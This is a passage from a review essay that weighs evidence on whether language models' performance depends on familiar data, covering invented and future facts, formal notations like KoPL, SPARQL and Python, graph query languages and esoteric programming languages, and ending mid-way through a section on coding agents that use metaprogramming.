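The large models' score of 4.92 on invented facts, like the GEM results, is good evidence that a model can describe a fact faithfully without knowing it. The small losses are weaker evidence that memory never interferes.

A false statement conflicts with a model's memory only if the model knows the true one. Obscure facts are therefore good for testing whether a model can manage without memory, but poor for testing whether memory interferes. If the models knew 40% of the facts, roughly the best score on CUS-QA, and swapping lowered scores only on those, the loss on known facts would be about 0.12 points, which is still small.

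The models' labels also suggest limited knowledge. The two large models classified 52% and 54% of the inputs correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing. These scores somewhat understate what the models knew, because they rarely used the label "fictional". About a third of the inputs were invented, but one of these models applied that label to only 9% of all inputs. It must therefore have made many of its errors by treating invented names as real, which is understandable for obscure villages and local artists. Some swapped facts, however, required no local knowledge to reject. One example describes the northernmost Czech national park as "the main railway station building in Prague".

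The scale also leaves little room for differences. The large models lost about 0.06 points on true facts and 0.08 on swapped ones, so nearly all their texts got full marks in both cases. The small models' scores in Upper Sorbian were already so close to the minimum that swapped facts could hardly lower them.

Unlike the GEM contest, the study also had no rule-based system to show how much harder the altered facts were to put into words. Swapping facts reduced fluency more than faithfulness, which suggests that odd combinations were simply awkward to express.

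The finding may not extend to tasks that require more than restating the input. Sun, Bai and Dredze gave six models passages that either agreed or conflicted with what the models believed. When a model only had to copy a sentence from the passage, the conflict made little difference. When it had to answer a question using only the passage, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its beliefs. GPT-5.2, the strongest of the six, had the largest drop, about 31 percentage points for implausible passages. Given these results, one would expect a small effect when models describe a few triples, since that is close to copying.

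### Freshly collected inputs

Another way to get unfamiliar data is to collect it after a model's training has ended. In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) built Quintd, a tool that downloads records from five public sources. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they collected 1,000 inputs and used half of them to test GPT-3.5 and three open models with 7 billion parameters. Human annotators and GPT-4 marked errors by comparing each generated text with its data, without reference texts that a model could have memorised.

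The annotators found at least one error in 76% to 86% of the open models' texts, and GPT-4 found at least one in 89% to 94% of them. The table gives the share of GPT-3.5's texts with an error.

| Input | New facts? | Human annotators | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-day weather forecasts | Yes | 75% | 99% |
| Ice-hockey results | Yes | 76% | 57% |
| Health statistics over time | Mostly not | 57% | 90% |
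| Phone specifications | Mostly not | 57% | 97% |
| Wikidata entries | Mostly not | 38% | 36% |

Newly downloaded data can still contain old facts. The weather and hockey records described events from the days around the download, but one of the phones came out in 2014, and some of the health statistics went back to 1950.

Annotators found that GPT-3.5 made errors most often on the two sources with new facts. Familiarity might have helped with the others, although GPT-4 found fewer errors in the hockey reports than in the descriptions of phones. The sources also differ in difficulty and length; by a later count, a weather record averages about 3,300 tokens and a Wikidata entry about 120. Because there were no familiar inputs of the same kind for comparison, the high error rates mostly show that models of the time handled such data poorly.

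The types of error are more informative. In the open models' texts about weather data, the annotators found an average of 4.7 contradictions and 1.9 claims that they could not confirm from the data. In texts about Wikidata entries, the averages were only 0.1 contradictions but 1.0 unconfirmed claims. Llama 2's description of the company Driven Brands, for instance, gave a founding year and a headquarters that GPT-4 could not find in the data. Such details could come from memory. But models also tend to pad their descriptions when an entry contains only a few facts. For example, another model wrote that businesses provide goods or services for money.

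Newer models make far fewer errors on the same test. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 made 0.76 errors per weather forecast and 0.37 per hockey report, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. GPT-3.5 had made 5.0 and 1.0, with GPT-4 as the judge. Because the judge changed, it is uncertain exactly how much the results improved, and the inputs had by then been public for more than two years.

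Song and colleagues suspect that models already know much of the phone data from pre-training. Even if they do, this knowledge did not prevent GPT-4.1 from making more errors on phones (1.05 per text) than on any other source. After Song and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on WebNLG, which contains encyclopaedic facts and no game reports, its errors on hockey fell from 0.63 to 0.02 per text. Practice at stating one kind of data evidently helped the model state another, and memorised facts about hockey could not explain this improvement.

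A better test of freshness would compare similar records from before and after a model's training cutoff, such as hockey results from two seasons.

### Generated future facts

In *Beyond Known Facts*, Amalvy and Huang (2026) made a comparison of this kind for the reverse task, in which a model extracts structured facts from a text. Each fact has a subject, a relation, an object and a date. The facts they generated were about the future, so no existing model could have seen them in training.

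The researchers started with dated facts from YAGO, a cleaned-up version of part of Wikidata. A program called TLogic learned rules from these facts, such as which events tend to follow which others, and used them to predict events for each day of 2026. The predictions only had to be plausible. After removing impossible results, such as a city supervising a doctoral student, the researchers had 4,209 facts. One was that Jacques Jones joins the Belgian football club Westerlo on 11 January 2026. Llama 3.3 70B then wrote a short news item about each fact.

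For comparison, the same model wrote items about real facts from 2022. Amalvy and Huang selected facts so that both sets had similar proportions of each relation and similar dates within the year. They tested Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, alone and as part of EDC. EDC also uses GPT-3.5 to match the extracted relations to YAGO's. The table shows F1 scores under the strictest scoring.

| System | Facts per text | 2022, real | 2026, generated | Difference |
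|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | One | 67.9 | 61.9 | 6.0 |
| EDC | One | 72.9 | 70.1 | 2.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Two to four | 84.2 | 83.0 | 1.1 |
| EDC | Two to four | 85.3 | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The differences are statistically significant for single facts but not for multiple facts. Most of the score therefore does not depend on having encountered the facts, even for a small model.

The year itself could also lower scores, because 2026 would have been rare in Mistral-7B's training text. To check, Amalvy and Huang changed only the years. Moving the real facts to 2026 lowered Mistral-7B's score on single facts from 67.9 to 65.9, and moving the generated facts to 2022 raised it from 61.9 to 64.7. When both sets had the same year, the gap was 3 to 4 points instead of 6, so the unfamiliar date accounted for a third to a half of the original gap.

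Amalvy and Huang attribute the rest to the facts being unseen, but the names may also have been less familiar. Their program picked the subjects of the generated facts at random from all the people and organisations that a relation allowed. The real facts from 2022 involve people and organisations active enough that year for someone to record an event, and these are probably better known on average. The experiments with invented words suggested that rare names are harder to copy exactly. The generated facts also attach real people to events that never happened, so they resemble the swapped facts in the Czech and Slovak study more than its invented ones. Using the same people and organisations in both sets would separate the effect of an unseen fact from that of an unfamiliar name.

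## The same request in different target languages

An experimenter can also ask the same question about the same facts and change only the formal language of the answer. If a model's ability depended mainly on how often a notation occurred in its training text, the model should do best in the most common notation. The results suggest that a notation's resemblance to something familiar matters more than its frequency, but this is hard to establish because notations also differ in difficulty.

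### One question in three notations

Liu and colleagues compared three notations for querying a database of facts. The question "How many silent films came out after 1930?", adapted from one of their examples, looks like this in KoPL:

`FindAll().FilterYear(publication date, 1930, >).FilterConcept(silent film).Count()`

The steps come in the order in which a person might do them. A SPARQL query describes a pattern instead:

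```
SELECT (COUNT(DISTINCT ?film) AS ?total) WHERE {
  ?film <pred:instance_of> ?type .
  ?type <pred:name> "silent film" .
  ?film <publication_date> ?date .
  ?date <pred:year> ?year .
  FILTER (?year > 1930) }
```

The query needs separate lines to link each film to its type, the type to its name, the film to its date and the date to its year. In Lambda DCS, a reader has to start with the innermost brackets:

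```
(call @listValue (call .size (call @filter
  (call @getProperty (call @singleton en.silent_film) (string !type))
  (string publication_date) (string >) (year 1930))))
```

SPARQL is a popular query language, whereas KoPL is a research notation that several members of the team had helped design. KoPL must have been far rarer in training text, so if only frequency mattered, models should write SPARQL better.

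### Reading and writing logical forms

In the reading task, twelve models turned logical forms into English questions, and in the writing task, the eight largest of them produced logical forms for questions. The strongest model was `text-davinci-003`, a version of GPT-3.5 from 2022.

Questions are hard to score automatically because the same question can be worded in many ways, so the team scored them indirectly. They took a training set of logical forms and replaced the human-written questions with ones the model wrote. They then trained a small semantic parser on the new pairs and tested it on human-written questions. For comparison, they trained the same parser on the original human questions. If the model misread many logical forms, the parser would learn wrong translations and be less accurate.

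The table gives the scores for `text-davinci-003` in per cent.

| | KoPL | SPARQL | Lambda DCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: parser trained on the model's questions | 88.1 | 73.8 | 79.0 |
| Reading: parser trained on human questions | 90.6 | 74.7 | 95.2 |
| Writing: the model's own logical forms | 41.6 | 22.5 | 10.0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the best models read formal languages about as well as people but write them much less well. The KoPL scores support the claim about reading, but the Lambda DCS scores do not, since the parser scored 16 points lower with the model's questions.

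The SPARQL reading scores are nearly useless for this purpose. FLAN-T5-XXL, another of the models, wrote questions that the team describes as almost unintelligible, yet the SPARQL parser trained on them still scored 68.1%. That parser first searches the database for likely logical forms, so it can often succeed even when its training questions are poor. A parser without this search scored 21.7% when trained on questions from `text-davinci-003` and 28.1% when trained on the human ones.

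The reading and writing scores are also on different scales. A parser trained on thousands of pairs can tolerate a fair number of bad questions, whereas every wrong logical form in the writing task counts as a failure. The difference between 88.1% and 41.6% therefore does not measure how much better the model reads than writes.

The prompt in the reading task included three examples with a similar structure, so the model may have copied the pattern of their questions. To test this, the team replaced the examples with one-sentence descriptions of KoPL's functions. On a smaller training set, the parser then scored 62.7%, compared with 84.6% for human questions. The model could therefore read a good deal of KoPL without examples, though most of KoPL's function names are plain English.

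The notations in the table come from different datasets. When the team wrote one dataset's logical forms in all three, `text-davinci-003` still did best with KoPL (41.6%), followed by SPARQL (14.2%) and Lambda DCS (4.2%). Some of this difference may come from the prompts, which held as many examples as would fit, so there were fewer examples in the longer notations. SPARQL also lacked the help with database names that it had in the main experiment.

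The small parser, trained on human questions from this dataset, also scored lower with Lambda DCS (76.1%) than with SPARQL (82.7%), so part of the large model's difficulty may come from the notation itself.

### Newer models and a grammar's own notation

Much stronger models still read better than they write when the notation has many arbitrary conventions. In *Scoring Both Directions*, Dan (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 on Minimal Recursion Semantics (MRS), which represents a sentence as a graph of predicates and their arguments. A hand-written grammar of English defines which predicates exist, and its software, ACE, can translate between English and MRS.

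With three examples in the prompt, Opus 5 turned MRS graphs into sentences with a BLEU score of 76, compared with 66 for an older system trained on 72,000 pairs. When it turned sentences into graphs, only 1.4% of its graphs matched the reference exactly. ACE matched 50.5%, but it had an advantage because the reference graphs come from the grammar ACE uses.

Most of Opus 5's graphs were closer to correct than the 1.4% figure suggests. It used 74% of the correct predicate names, and many of its errors were near misses, such as `_find_v_1` for `_find_v_mental`. When Dan ignored the grammar's labels and compared only the base words, the F1 score was 84. The prompt did not list the grammar's predicates, so the model had to recall these labels or work them out from three examples. A reader of the graph needs only to recognise that `_find_v_mental` relates to finding. However, the models also attached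 some arguments to the wrong predicates, which the lack of a predicate list does not explain.

High BLEU scores are weaker evidence than they seem that a model has read the MRS graph, because the graph contains the base forms of most of the sentence's words. A model could often arrange those words into a plausible sentence while ignoring some of the links between them. Dan partly checked this by parsing the generated sentences with ACE. The parses of Opus 5's sentences matched the input graphs almost as well (89.8) as the parses of the original sentences did (91.0).

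Memorised sentences explain little of the result. When Dan replaced one noun in both the graph and the reference sentence for 140 pairs, BLEU fell by 3.2 points. Some of the drop could come from the new sentences being less natural.

### Replacing specialised notations with Python

Liu and colleagues attribute KoPL's advantage to its closeness to natural language. But KoPL also looks like a chain of function calls in Python or JavaScript, so the models may have drawn on what they learned from code.

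Bogin, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Code to Improve In-context Learning for Semantic Parsing*, tested how much code could help by rewriting three semantic parsing benchmarks in Python. They gave GPT-3.5 ten examples in each prompt. One benchmark was GeoQuery, which has its own notation, FunQL. The question "How high is the highest point in the largest state?" becomes

`answer(elevation_1(highest(place(loc_2(largest(state(all)))))))`

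In Python, the same request is

```
biggest = max(geo_model.states, key=lambda s: s.size)
return biggest.high_point.elevation
```

A model that has learned Python can already use `max`, but it has to infer from a few examples that `loc_2` means "located in".

The team also added a description of the available classes and functions to some prompts. The table shows accuracy in per cent on a split of SMCalFlow that tests compositional generalisation. SMCalFlow consists of requests to a calendar assistant, and its original notation is Dataflow.

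| | No description | Full description |
|---|---|---|
| Dataflow | 7.3 | 20.7 |
| Python | 28.0 | 66.7 |

Python alone added 21 points and the description alone added 13, but together they added 59, which the paper's abstract gives as a change from 7.9% to 66.5%. Bogin and colleagues suggest that descriptions work better with Python because code often defines a function in one place and uses it in another. Python with a description also nearly closed the gap between this split and a random one, on which it scored 69.2%.

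Much of the original difficulty came from missing information. Ten random examples do not use every function, and a model cannot guess the names of the rest. Just listing the names in the Python prompt raised accuracy from 28.0% to 46.9%.

Python also had some advantages besides familiarity. The team designed the Python functions themselves, and on SMCalFlow each function did more. For example, a single call to `add_event` replaced several layers of Dataflow. The average program shrank from 373 characters to 174. But shorter programs can't explain Python's gains in general, because on GeoQuery the Python programs were more than twice as long as the FunQL ones, and accuracy without a description still rose from 37.6% to 72.6% on the random split.

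Python programs can also store intermediate results in variables, such as `biggest` above. When the team rewrote the example programs as single lines, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 60.4% on the compositional SMCalFlow split but hardly changed on GeoQuery. An OpenAI model had written most of the Python examples, so their style may also have suited GPT-3.5 particularly well.

### Rare and common programming languages

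If Python helped because it is common, rarer programming languages should help less. Bogin and colleagues tested this with Scala, JavaScript and SQL. They estimated each language's frequency from its share of The Stack, a large corpus of GitHub code. The accuracy figures below are averages over three ways of splitting GeoQuery.

| Language | Share of The Stack | No description | With description |
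|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 19.6% | 75.8% | 79.5% |
| SQL | 4.9% | 61.4% | 72.5% |
| Python | 2.5% | 61.3% | 81.5% |
| Scala | 0.1% | 76.6% | 83.1% |
| FunQL | – | 37.8% | 54.5% |

Scala did at least as well as Python and JavaScript, although it is 25 times rarer than Python and almost 200 times rarer than JavaScript. With a description, the differences between these three languages were small and mean little, since one of the test sets had only 100 questions. SQL did clearly worse than the others with a description, but as well as Python without one.

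The comparison is not perfectly even. The team ran the SQL and Python programs directly but automatically converted the Scala and JavaScript programs into Python first. They checked that the conversion was faithful, but it could still have repaired small mistakes that would have stopped a program from running. The SQL data is also laid out differently, so a query may have to join tables to find what a Python program can read from a single attribute. SQL's lower score may therefore reflect harder queries.

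The Stack is also only a stand-in for GPT-3.5's unpublished training data, and 0.1% of a very large corpus is still a lot of Scala code. The experiment is good evidence that frequency has little effect among reasonably common languages, but it doesn't test very rare ones.

To test rarer notations, the team used simplified versions of two of the originals. Dataflow-Simple has fewer functions than Dataflow and writes them in the style of ordinary code. A request for an appointment in Central Park on Friday becomes

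`CreateEvent(AND(at_location(Central Park), starts_at(NextDOW(FRIDAY))))`

The table gives accuracy in per cent on SMCalFlow, with a description in every prompt.

| Notation | Random split | Compositional split |
|---|---|---|
| Dataflow | 40.8 | 22.0 |
| Dataflow-Simple | 59.7 | 63.9 |
| Python | 69.3 | about 70 |
| Scala | 69.2 | 72.4 |

Although Dataflow-Simple is rare, it came close to the programming languages on the compositional split. But without the description in the prompt, it scored only 22.7%, compared with 45.9% for Scala. A model can apparently use unfamiliar functions if they are arranged in a familiar way and the prompt explains them.

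Simplifying Lambda DCS helped much less. Removing redundant keywords and brackets shortened the expressions by 42%, but accuracy on Overnight, the third benchmark, stayed at about 38% on the random split and rose only from 23% to 32% on the harder one. Accuracy with Python was 65% and 73% on the same splits, so shortening a notation is evidently not enough by itself.

### What to count as familiar

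Bogin and colleagues conclude that a language's similarity to general-purpose code matters more than its frequency. This can also be described in terms of frequency, since counts of a language's name miss how often its features appear in other languages. Scala, Python and JavaScript all have function calls, lists, filters and ways to find a maximum, so a model can learn much of what it needs for one of them from the others.

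For illustration, suppose that half of what a model learns from JavaScript and Python carries over to Scala. Scala's effective share of The Stack would then be

0.1% + 0.5 × (19.6% + 2.5%) ≈ 11%,

which is more than a hundred times its nominal share. On this view, Scala's good result does not show that frequency is unimportant. The relevant frequency is that of the constructions a program uses, whatever language they occurred in.

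The weakness of this explanation is that one can judge resemblance after seeing the results. FunQL looks much like code because it consists of nested function calls, yet it did much worse than Scala. This could be because `loc_2` is an unusual name or because programmers seldom nest seven functions, but someone could have found similar reasons if FunQL had done well. A proper test would need a measure of resemblance chosen in advance, such as how well a model predicts text in the notation before seeing any examples.

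### Varying the amount of code in pre-training

Unlike these experiments, *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* varied the training data. The team pre-trained five small models (374 million parameters) for each mixture of English and code. In one set-up, the total stayed at 132 billion tokens while the share of code varied from none to 90%. In the other, the amount of English stayed the same and the team added code, up to half of the total.

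The team then fine-tuned the models on COGS and on COGS-vf, a variant with a simpler notation. In COGS-vf, "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" becomes

`eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = *cake(nmod.on = *bed))`

COGS-vf notation looks much like a Python function call with named arguments. The models cannot have encountered the notation itself, because it dates from 2022 and their pre-training corpora date from 2020 or earlier.

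Code helped most on the structural items of COGS-vf. With the total amount of text fixed, a straight line fitted to the results rises from about 19% accuracy without code to 32% with 90% code, though individual results scatter widely around it. In the other set-up, where code was added as extra text, the fitted accuracy was about 24% when half of the text was code. Models given the same amount of extra English text instead scored about 15%, so the benefit came from the code and not just from more training.

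The effect was much smaller elsewhere. Lexical items in both notations improved by at most about 2 points over the ranges tested, and extra English helped them almost as much as code did. Accuracy on the structural items of COGS, whose notation is less like code, stayed below 2%. This fits the idea that code helps with notations that resemble it, but the COGS items may have been too hard for models of this size to show any benefit.

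The team tested whether code mainly teaches a model to close its brackets, and found that more code generally did not make the brackets balance more often. They conclude that the models had instead become better at assigning arguments to their roles. However, balanced brackets are only a crude sign of a well-formed expression.

Training on code did not improve compositional generalisation on every task. When the models had to turn active English sentences into passive ones, a higher share of code in the training data lowered their accuracy, even when the amount of English stayed the same. The effect of code therefore seems to depend on the form of the output.

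### Logically equivalent formulas

Comparing programming languages changes the vocabulary, the available functions and the arrangement all at once. A smaller change is to rewrite a logical formula in an equivalent form, as Funakura, Kim and Mineshima (2025), in *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing*, did. Their original formula for a sentence such as "There is no dog running in the park" has this form:

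`-exists x5.(_dog(x5) & exists e6.(_run(e6) & (subj(e6) = x5) & exists x7.(_park(x7) & _in(e6,x7))))`

The minus sign means "not", and `e6` stands for the event of running. The standardised version moves all the variables to the front, renumbers them and drops the underscores:

`-exists e1 x2 x3.(dog(x2) & run(e1) & (subj(e1) = x2) & park(x3) & in(e1,x3))`

The team scored the models' formulas with a theorem prover, a program that checks whether one formula follows from another. A generated formula counted as correct if it and the reference each followed from the other. Unlike exact match, this test isn't affected by differences in order or variable names that don't change a formula's meaning.

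The prover's check is also stricter than measuring how much two formulas overlap. Suppose one model's formula turns a person who ate into the thing eaten, and another's correctly describes a jump but adds that it was high. In the team's examples, errors of these two kinds both get an overlap score of 0.5. The prover finds that the formula about the high jump implies the correct one, but that neither of the two formulas about eating implies the other.

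The table compares two sizes of T5 trained on 2,392 examples with GPT-5, which received only five examples and used minimal reasoning.

| Model | Formulas | Overlap with reference | Logically equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | Original | 54% | 19% |
| T5-Small | Standardised | 75% | 44% |
| T5-Base | Original | 87% | 63% |
| T5-Base | Standardised | 88% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | Standardised | 80% | 51% |

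Standardising the formulas without changing their meaning more than doubled T5-Small's accuracy. Neither version was probably common in T5's training text, so a difference in frequency probably doesn't explain the gain. The standardised formulas have less nesting and more predictable variables, and T5-Small's share of ill-formed outputs fell from 24% to 2%. T5-Base gained much less, as one would expect if the original formulas were harder mainly because of the smaller model's limited capacity.

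T5-Base also outscored GPT-5, a much more capable model, which suggests that the test partly measures knowledge of the team's conventions. The prover treats `loud` and `loudly` as unrelated symbols, so a formula with the wrong one fails even if a person would interpret it correctly. GPT-4o classified 82% of the errors in T5-Base's well-formed outputs as wrong predicate names or wrong numbers of quantifiers. Funakura and colleagues regard both as real misinterpretations of the sentence, which seems right for some of the quantifier errors but too harsh for a mismatched word ending.

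A common format does not always help. In *Semantic Parsing for Evaluating Large Language Models*, de Vergnette and Amblard (2026) had several models translate sentences into YARN, which represents who did what separately from features such as tense and modality. They wrote the YARN structures either in JSON, a very common data format, or in a logic-like notation, and neither was consistently better. Models captured time and negation more reliably than quantification. Adding part of the correct answer to the prompt helped some models but hurt others. De Vergnette and Amblard conclude that current models have a limited ability to produce fully formal representations of meaning.

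### New query languages with and without examples

Comparisons of widely used query languages also have to allow for differences in difficulty. Sivasubramaniam, Osei-Akoto and colleagues (2024), in *SM3-Text-to-Query*, wrote queries for the same 10,000 medical questions in four languages. The queries averaged 7 tokens in Cypher (a language for graph databases), 10 in SQL, 29 in MongoDB's language and 31 in SPARQL. A model could do worse in SPARQL simply because its queries are longer.

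One way around this is to measure how much a few examples help in each language, because examples show the notation but leave the questions and the correct queries unchanged. *Text2GraphQuery-Bench* (Lyu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) tested six large models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 2,783 questions in three graph query languages. Cypher is well established. GQL is a new international standard that borrows from Cypher. SQL/PGQ, which dates from 2023, puts graph patterns inside ordinary SQL. The table gives the models' average execution accuracy in per cent.

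| Language | No examples | Three examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cypher | 51.8 | 53.6 | 1.8 |
| GQL | 45.5 | 53.0 | 7.5 |
| SQL/PGQ | 0.8 | 36.2 | 35.4 |

Cypher serves as the control because the models already knew it, and three examples helped them little there. The gain was 6 points larger in GQL and 34 points larger in SQL/PGQ. With the examples, the models did about as well in GQL as in Cypher, so most of the original gap between those two languages came from unfamiliar notation. In SQL/PGQ, three of the models reached about 51%, and the other three stayed between 16% and 27%.

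GQL's fairly good score without examples fits the idea that resemblance to a familiar language helps. SQL/PGQ fits it less easily, because it resembles SQL, which is far more common than Cypher. The models often wrote the wrong dialect of SQL or left out `GRAPH_TABLE`, the part that introduces a graph pattern. Resemblance can evidently mislead a model when the familiar syntax is wrong in the new language.

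Unfamiliar grammar was only part of the problem. Without examples, 76% of Claude Opus 4.8's SQL/PGQ queries were grammatically valid, but only 3% returned the right result. Each language also ran on a different database system, so the examples may have taught the models the Oracle system's conventions as well as SQL/PGQ.

Lyu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, on the benchmark's training examples. Its accuracy rose from zero to 40% in SQL/PGQ and from 16% to 45% in GQL, but only from 26% to 36% in Cypher. The small model therefore learned the new languages at least as well as the established one, and its low initial scores in them poorly predicted its accuracy after fine-tuning.

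## Rare programming languages and symbols with changed meanings

Scala, the rarest programming language in Bogin and colleagues' comparison, has a lot of public code. Esoteric languages, which people mostly invent as jokes or puzzles, are far rarer. If models write good Python only because they have processed so much of it, they should do badly in these languages even when the prompt explains them. They did very badly in a 2026 benchmark, but one of the same models later solved almost every problem once it could run code. This suggests that the main obstacle was how hard the languages are to write.

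An experimenter can also change what symbols mean in a familiar language. This tests more directly whether a model follows the new rules or repeats patterns it has memorised.

### Eighty problems in five esoteric languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on the same 80 programming problems in ordinary and esoteric languages. The table shows the best score any model reached in each language. The third column gives the number of GitHub repositories whose owners had tagged them with the language's name.

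| Language | How a program works | Repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary code | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands change numbers on a tape | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks count | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Execution moves in four directions across a grid of characters | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Functions act on other functions, with no variables | 25 | 1.2% |
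| Shakespeare | The dialogue of a play sets and prints values | 11 | 2.5% |

By this count, the esoteric languages are from 340 to more than 60,000 times rarer than Python. Tags miss many repositories, but they should give a rough idea of the differences.

The problems range from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list, with 20 at each of four levels of difficulty. A program had to pass all six tests to count as correct. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every problem in both Python and JavaScript, and Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 each missed one in each language. In the esoteric languages, no model solved any problem above the easiest level.

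### Prompts and limits on attempts

Every prompt contained documentation for the language, including its full set of instructions and some short programs. In the first condition, the model received only the documentation and the problem, and had to write the program without running it. The second condition added three solved problems.

In the other three conditions, the model could revise its program up to five times after an interpreter had run it. In one, the model worked directly from the interpreter's output. In another, a second call to a model first produced a written explanation of the errors. The third divided the work into planning, coding and criticism. The feedback included the inputs and expected outputs of the six tests used for scoring, which can only have made the task easier.

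Each condition had 2,000 combinations of model, problem and language. Of these, the models solved 26 with the documentation alone and 31 with the solved examples. Direct feedback from the interpreter raised this to about 46, and the two more elaborate procedures did no better. Giving each model eight attempts at every problem from the documentation also made little difference, with a best score of 8.8% in any language.

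The result for the solved examples is odd because they all came from the 80 test problems. If an example was still in the prompt when a model was tested on the same problem, the model only had to copy the answer. Yet no model solved any Whitespace problem, even with three working Whitespace programs in the prompt. The team may have removed each example when testing the same problem. If not, the models were failing at something other than programming.

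### Two patterns of failure

Sharma and Chopra sorted GPT-5.4's failures by the stage at which they occurred. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the interpreter rejected only 15% to 20% of the programs, while 35% to 60% ran to the end but printed the wrong output. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of the programs failed before they could run. Sharma and Chopra conclude that models cannot learn the grammar of the rarest languages from documentation, and that they know the grammar of the less rare ones but cannot translate an algorithm into them.

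Their own counts do not quite support this division, because Befunge-98 has fewer repositories than Whitespace. (The tag "whitespace" may also cover tools that tidy up ordinary code, in which case the language is rarer than it looks.) The pattern also differs from the one on the *EsoLang-Bench* project page, which describes the benchmark's first version. There, 93.4% of the errors in Befunge-98 and 59.2% of those in Shakespeare occurred while the program was running. The two analyses may have used different models or error categories, but the types of failure evidently do not depend on the language alone.

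The zero for Whitespace should be treated with particular caution. GPT-5.4 often surrounded its program with visible text, such as an English introduction, and Sharma and Chopra attribute the failures to this. They describe visible characters as harmless in Whitespace in one passage, but report in another that the interpreter rejected them. If it did, a correct program with a heading above it would have failed. Routine processing could also delete a correct answer, because trimming blank space from the ends of a reply would remove an entire Whitespace program. Sharma and Chopra checked that the models' tokenisers could reproduce a Whitespace program exactly, but this does not rule out a problem later in the process.

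### Rarity or difficulty?

The inventors of these languages deliberately made them hard to write in. Sharma and Chopra describe this as a more important source of difficulty than the lack of training data. Rarer languages therefore also tend to be harder, and low scores alone cannot show whether rarity or difficulty is the cause.

Adding two integers takes one short line of Python. In Brainfuck, input arrives one character at a time as a numerical code, and each cell of the tape holds a number from 0 to 255. The paper prints this first attempt by a model:

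`,>,[<+>-]<.`

The program reads one character into the first cell and another into the second. The loop in square brackets then moves the second number into the first cell one unit at a time, and the full stop prints the result as a character. Given the input "5 7", the program reads the character "5" (code 53) and the space after it (code 32), adds their codes and prints "U" (code 85).

A correct program has to skip the space, turn codes into digits, handle minus signs and, because one of the tests is 999 + 1, carry from one digit to the next. A program that later passed all six tests was 24,500 characters long. Someone who knew exactly what all eight commands do could easily make a mistake writing it.

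Among the five languages, rarity hardly predicts the scores. Brainfuck has 24 times as many repositories as Befunge-98 but a lower best score, and Shakespeare is the rarest but has the third-highest best score. The rank correlation between repositories and best score is only 0.1, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Five languages are too few to show that rarity has no effect, especially as the scores are based on a handful of solved problems.

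In an appendix, Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty does not explain the gap. They point out that AI systems have solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems, found better algorithms and settled some open mathematical questions, so hard tasks do not generally reduce accuracy to single digits. They add that models' scores decline gradually, instead of dropping to zero, as the mathematical functions they analyse become more deeply nested. They also note that models do well in Rust, which is less common than Python.

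Most of this does not address the objection that Brainfuck may be an awkward language to solve the problems in. The Python scores already show that the models can solve them, and success at mathematics in ordinary notation does not show how awkward Brainfuck is. Rust is a better comparison, but it is more common than Brainfuck and much easier to write, because it has variables, functions and built-in arithmetic.

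Sharma and Chopra concede that a firm causal conclusion would need a controlled experiment. A researcher could invent several small languages of equal complexity and vary how much of each goes into a model's training text. This would resemble Singh's experiment, but with languages instead of test answers planted in the training text.

### Pyth and its resemblance to Python

*In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (Wang, Amjith and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four other rare languages: Minipy, Pyth, Rhokell and 0815. Sharma and Chopra report that in-context learning raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%. Pyth derives from Python, and they suggest that examples helped because models could draw on their knowledge of Python, which doesn't help with languages that use a tape or a grid.

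This fits the earlier finding that resemblance to common code matters, although Pyth resembles Python in its operations rather than its appearance. Pyth shares operations such as sorting a list or applying a function to every item, but it shortens most commands to single characters, so `+1Q` prints the input plus one.

Those operations also make Pyth easier. A programmer can sort a list with one character in Pyth, but has to build the procedure from single steps in Brainfuck. Examples may have helped more in Pyth because a model only needed to learn the names of ready-made commands. The two studies also used different models and problems, so the contrast between them is suggestive at best.

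### Agents that write their own tools

A follow-up experiment gives much better evidence about difficulty. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the same 80 problems to coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run programs. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow.

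The agents could run their programs as often as they liked and submit up to three answers per problem. After each submission, they learned only how many of the six tests it had passed. They worked through the problems in order and could keep any tools they made. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The first row repeats GPT-5.4's best scores from the original experiment.

| Model | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
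|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, original prompts | 0 | 2.5 | 11.2 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.4, agent | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, agent | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, agent | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, agent | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, agent | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K2.5, agent | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

GPT-5.4 missed only one of the 320 problems. These languages were as rare in its training data as before, so rarity cannot explain why it did so badly in the first experiment. The agents are also unlikely to have memorised the benchmark, which came out in March 2026, after Opus 4.6 and at about the same time as GPT-5.4.

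The strongest agents mostly did not write Brainfuck or Befunge-98 themselves. They wrote Python programs that generated it, a technique called metaprogramming. For illustration, this Python function produces the Brainfuck code that adds the number in the current cell to another cell a given distance to the right:

```
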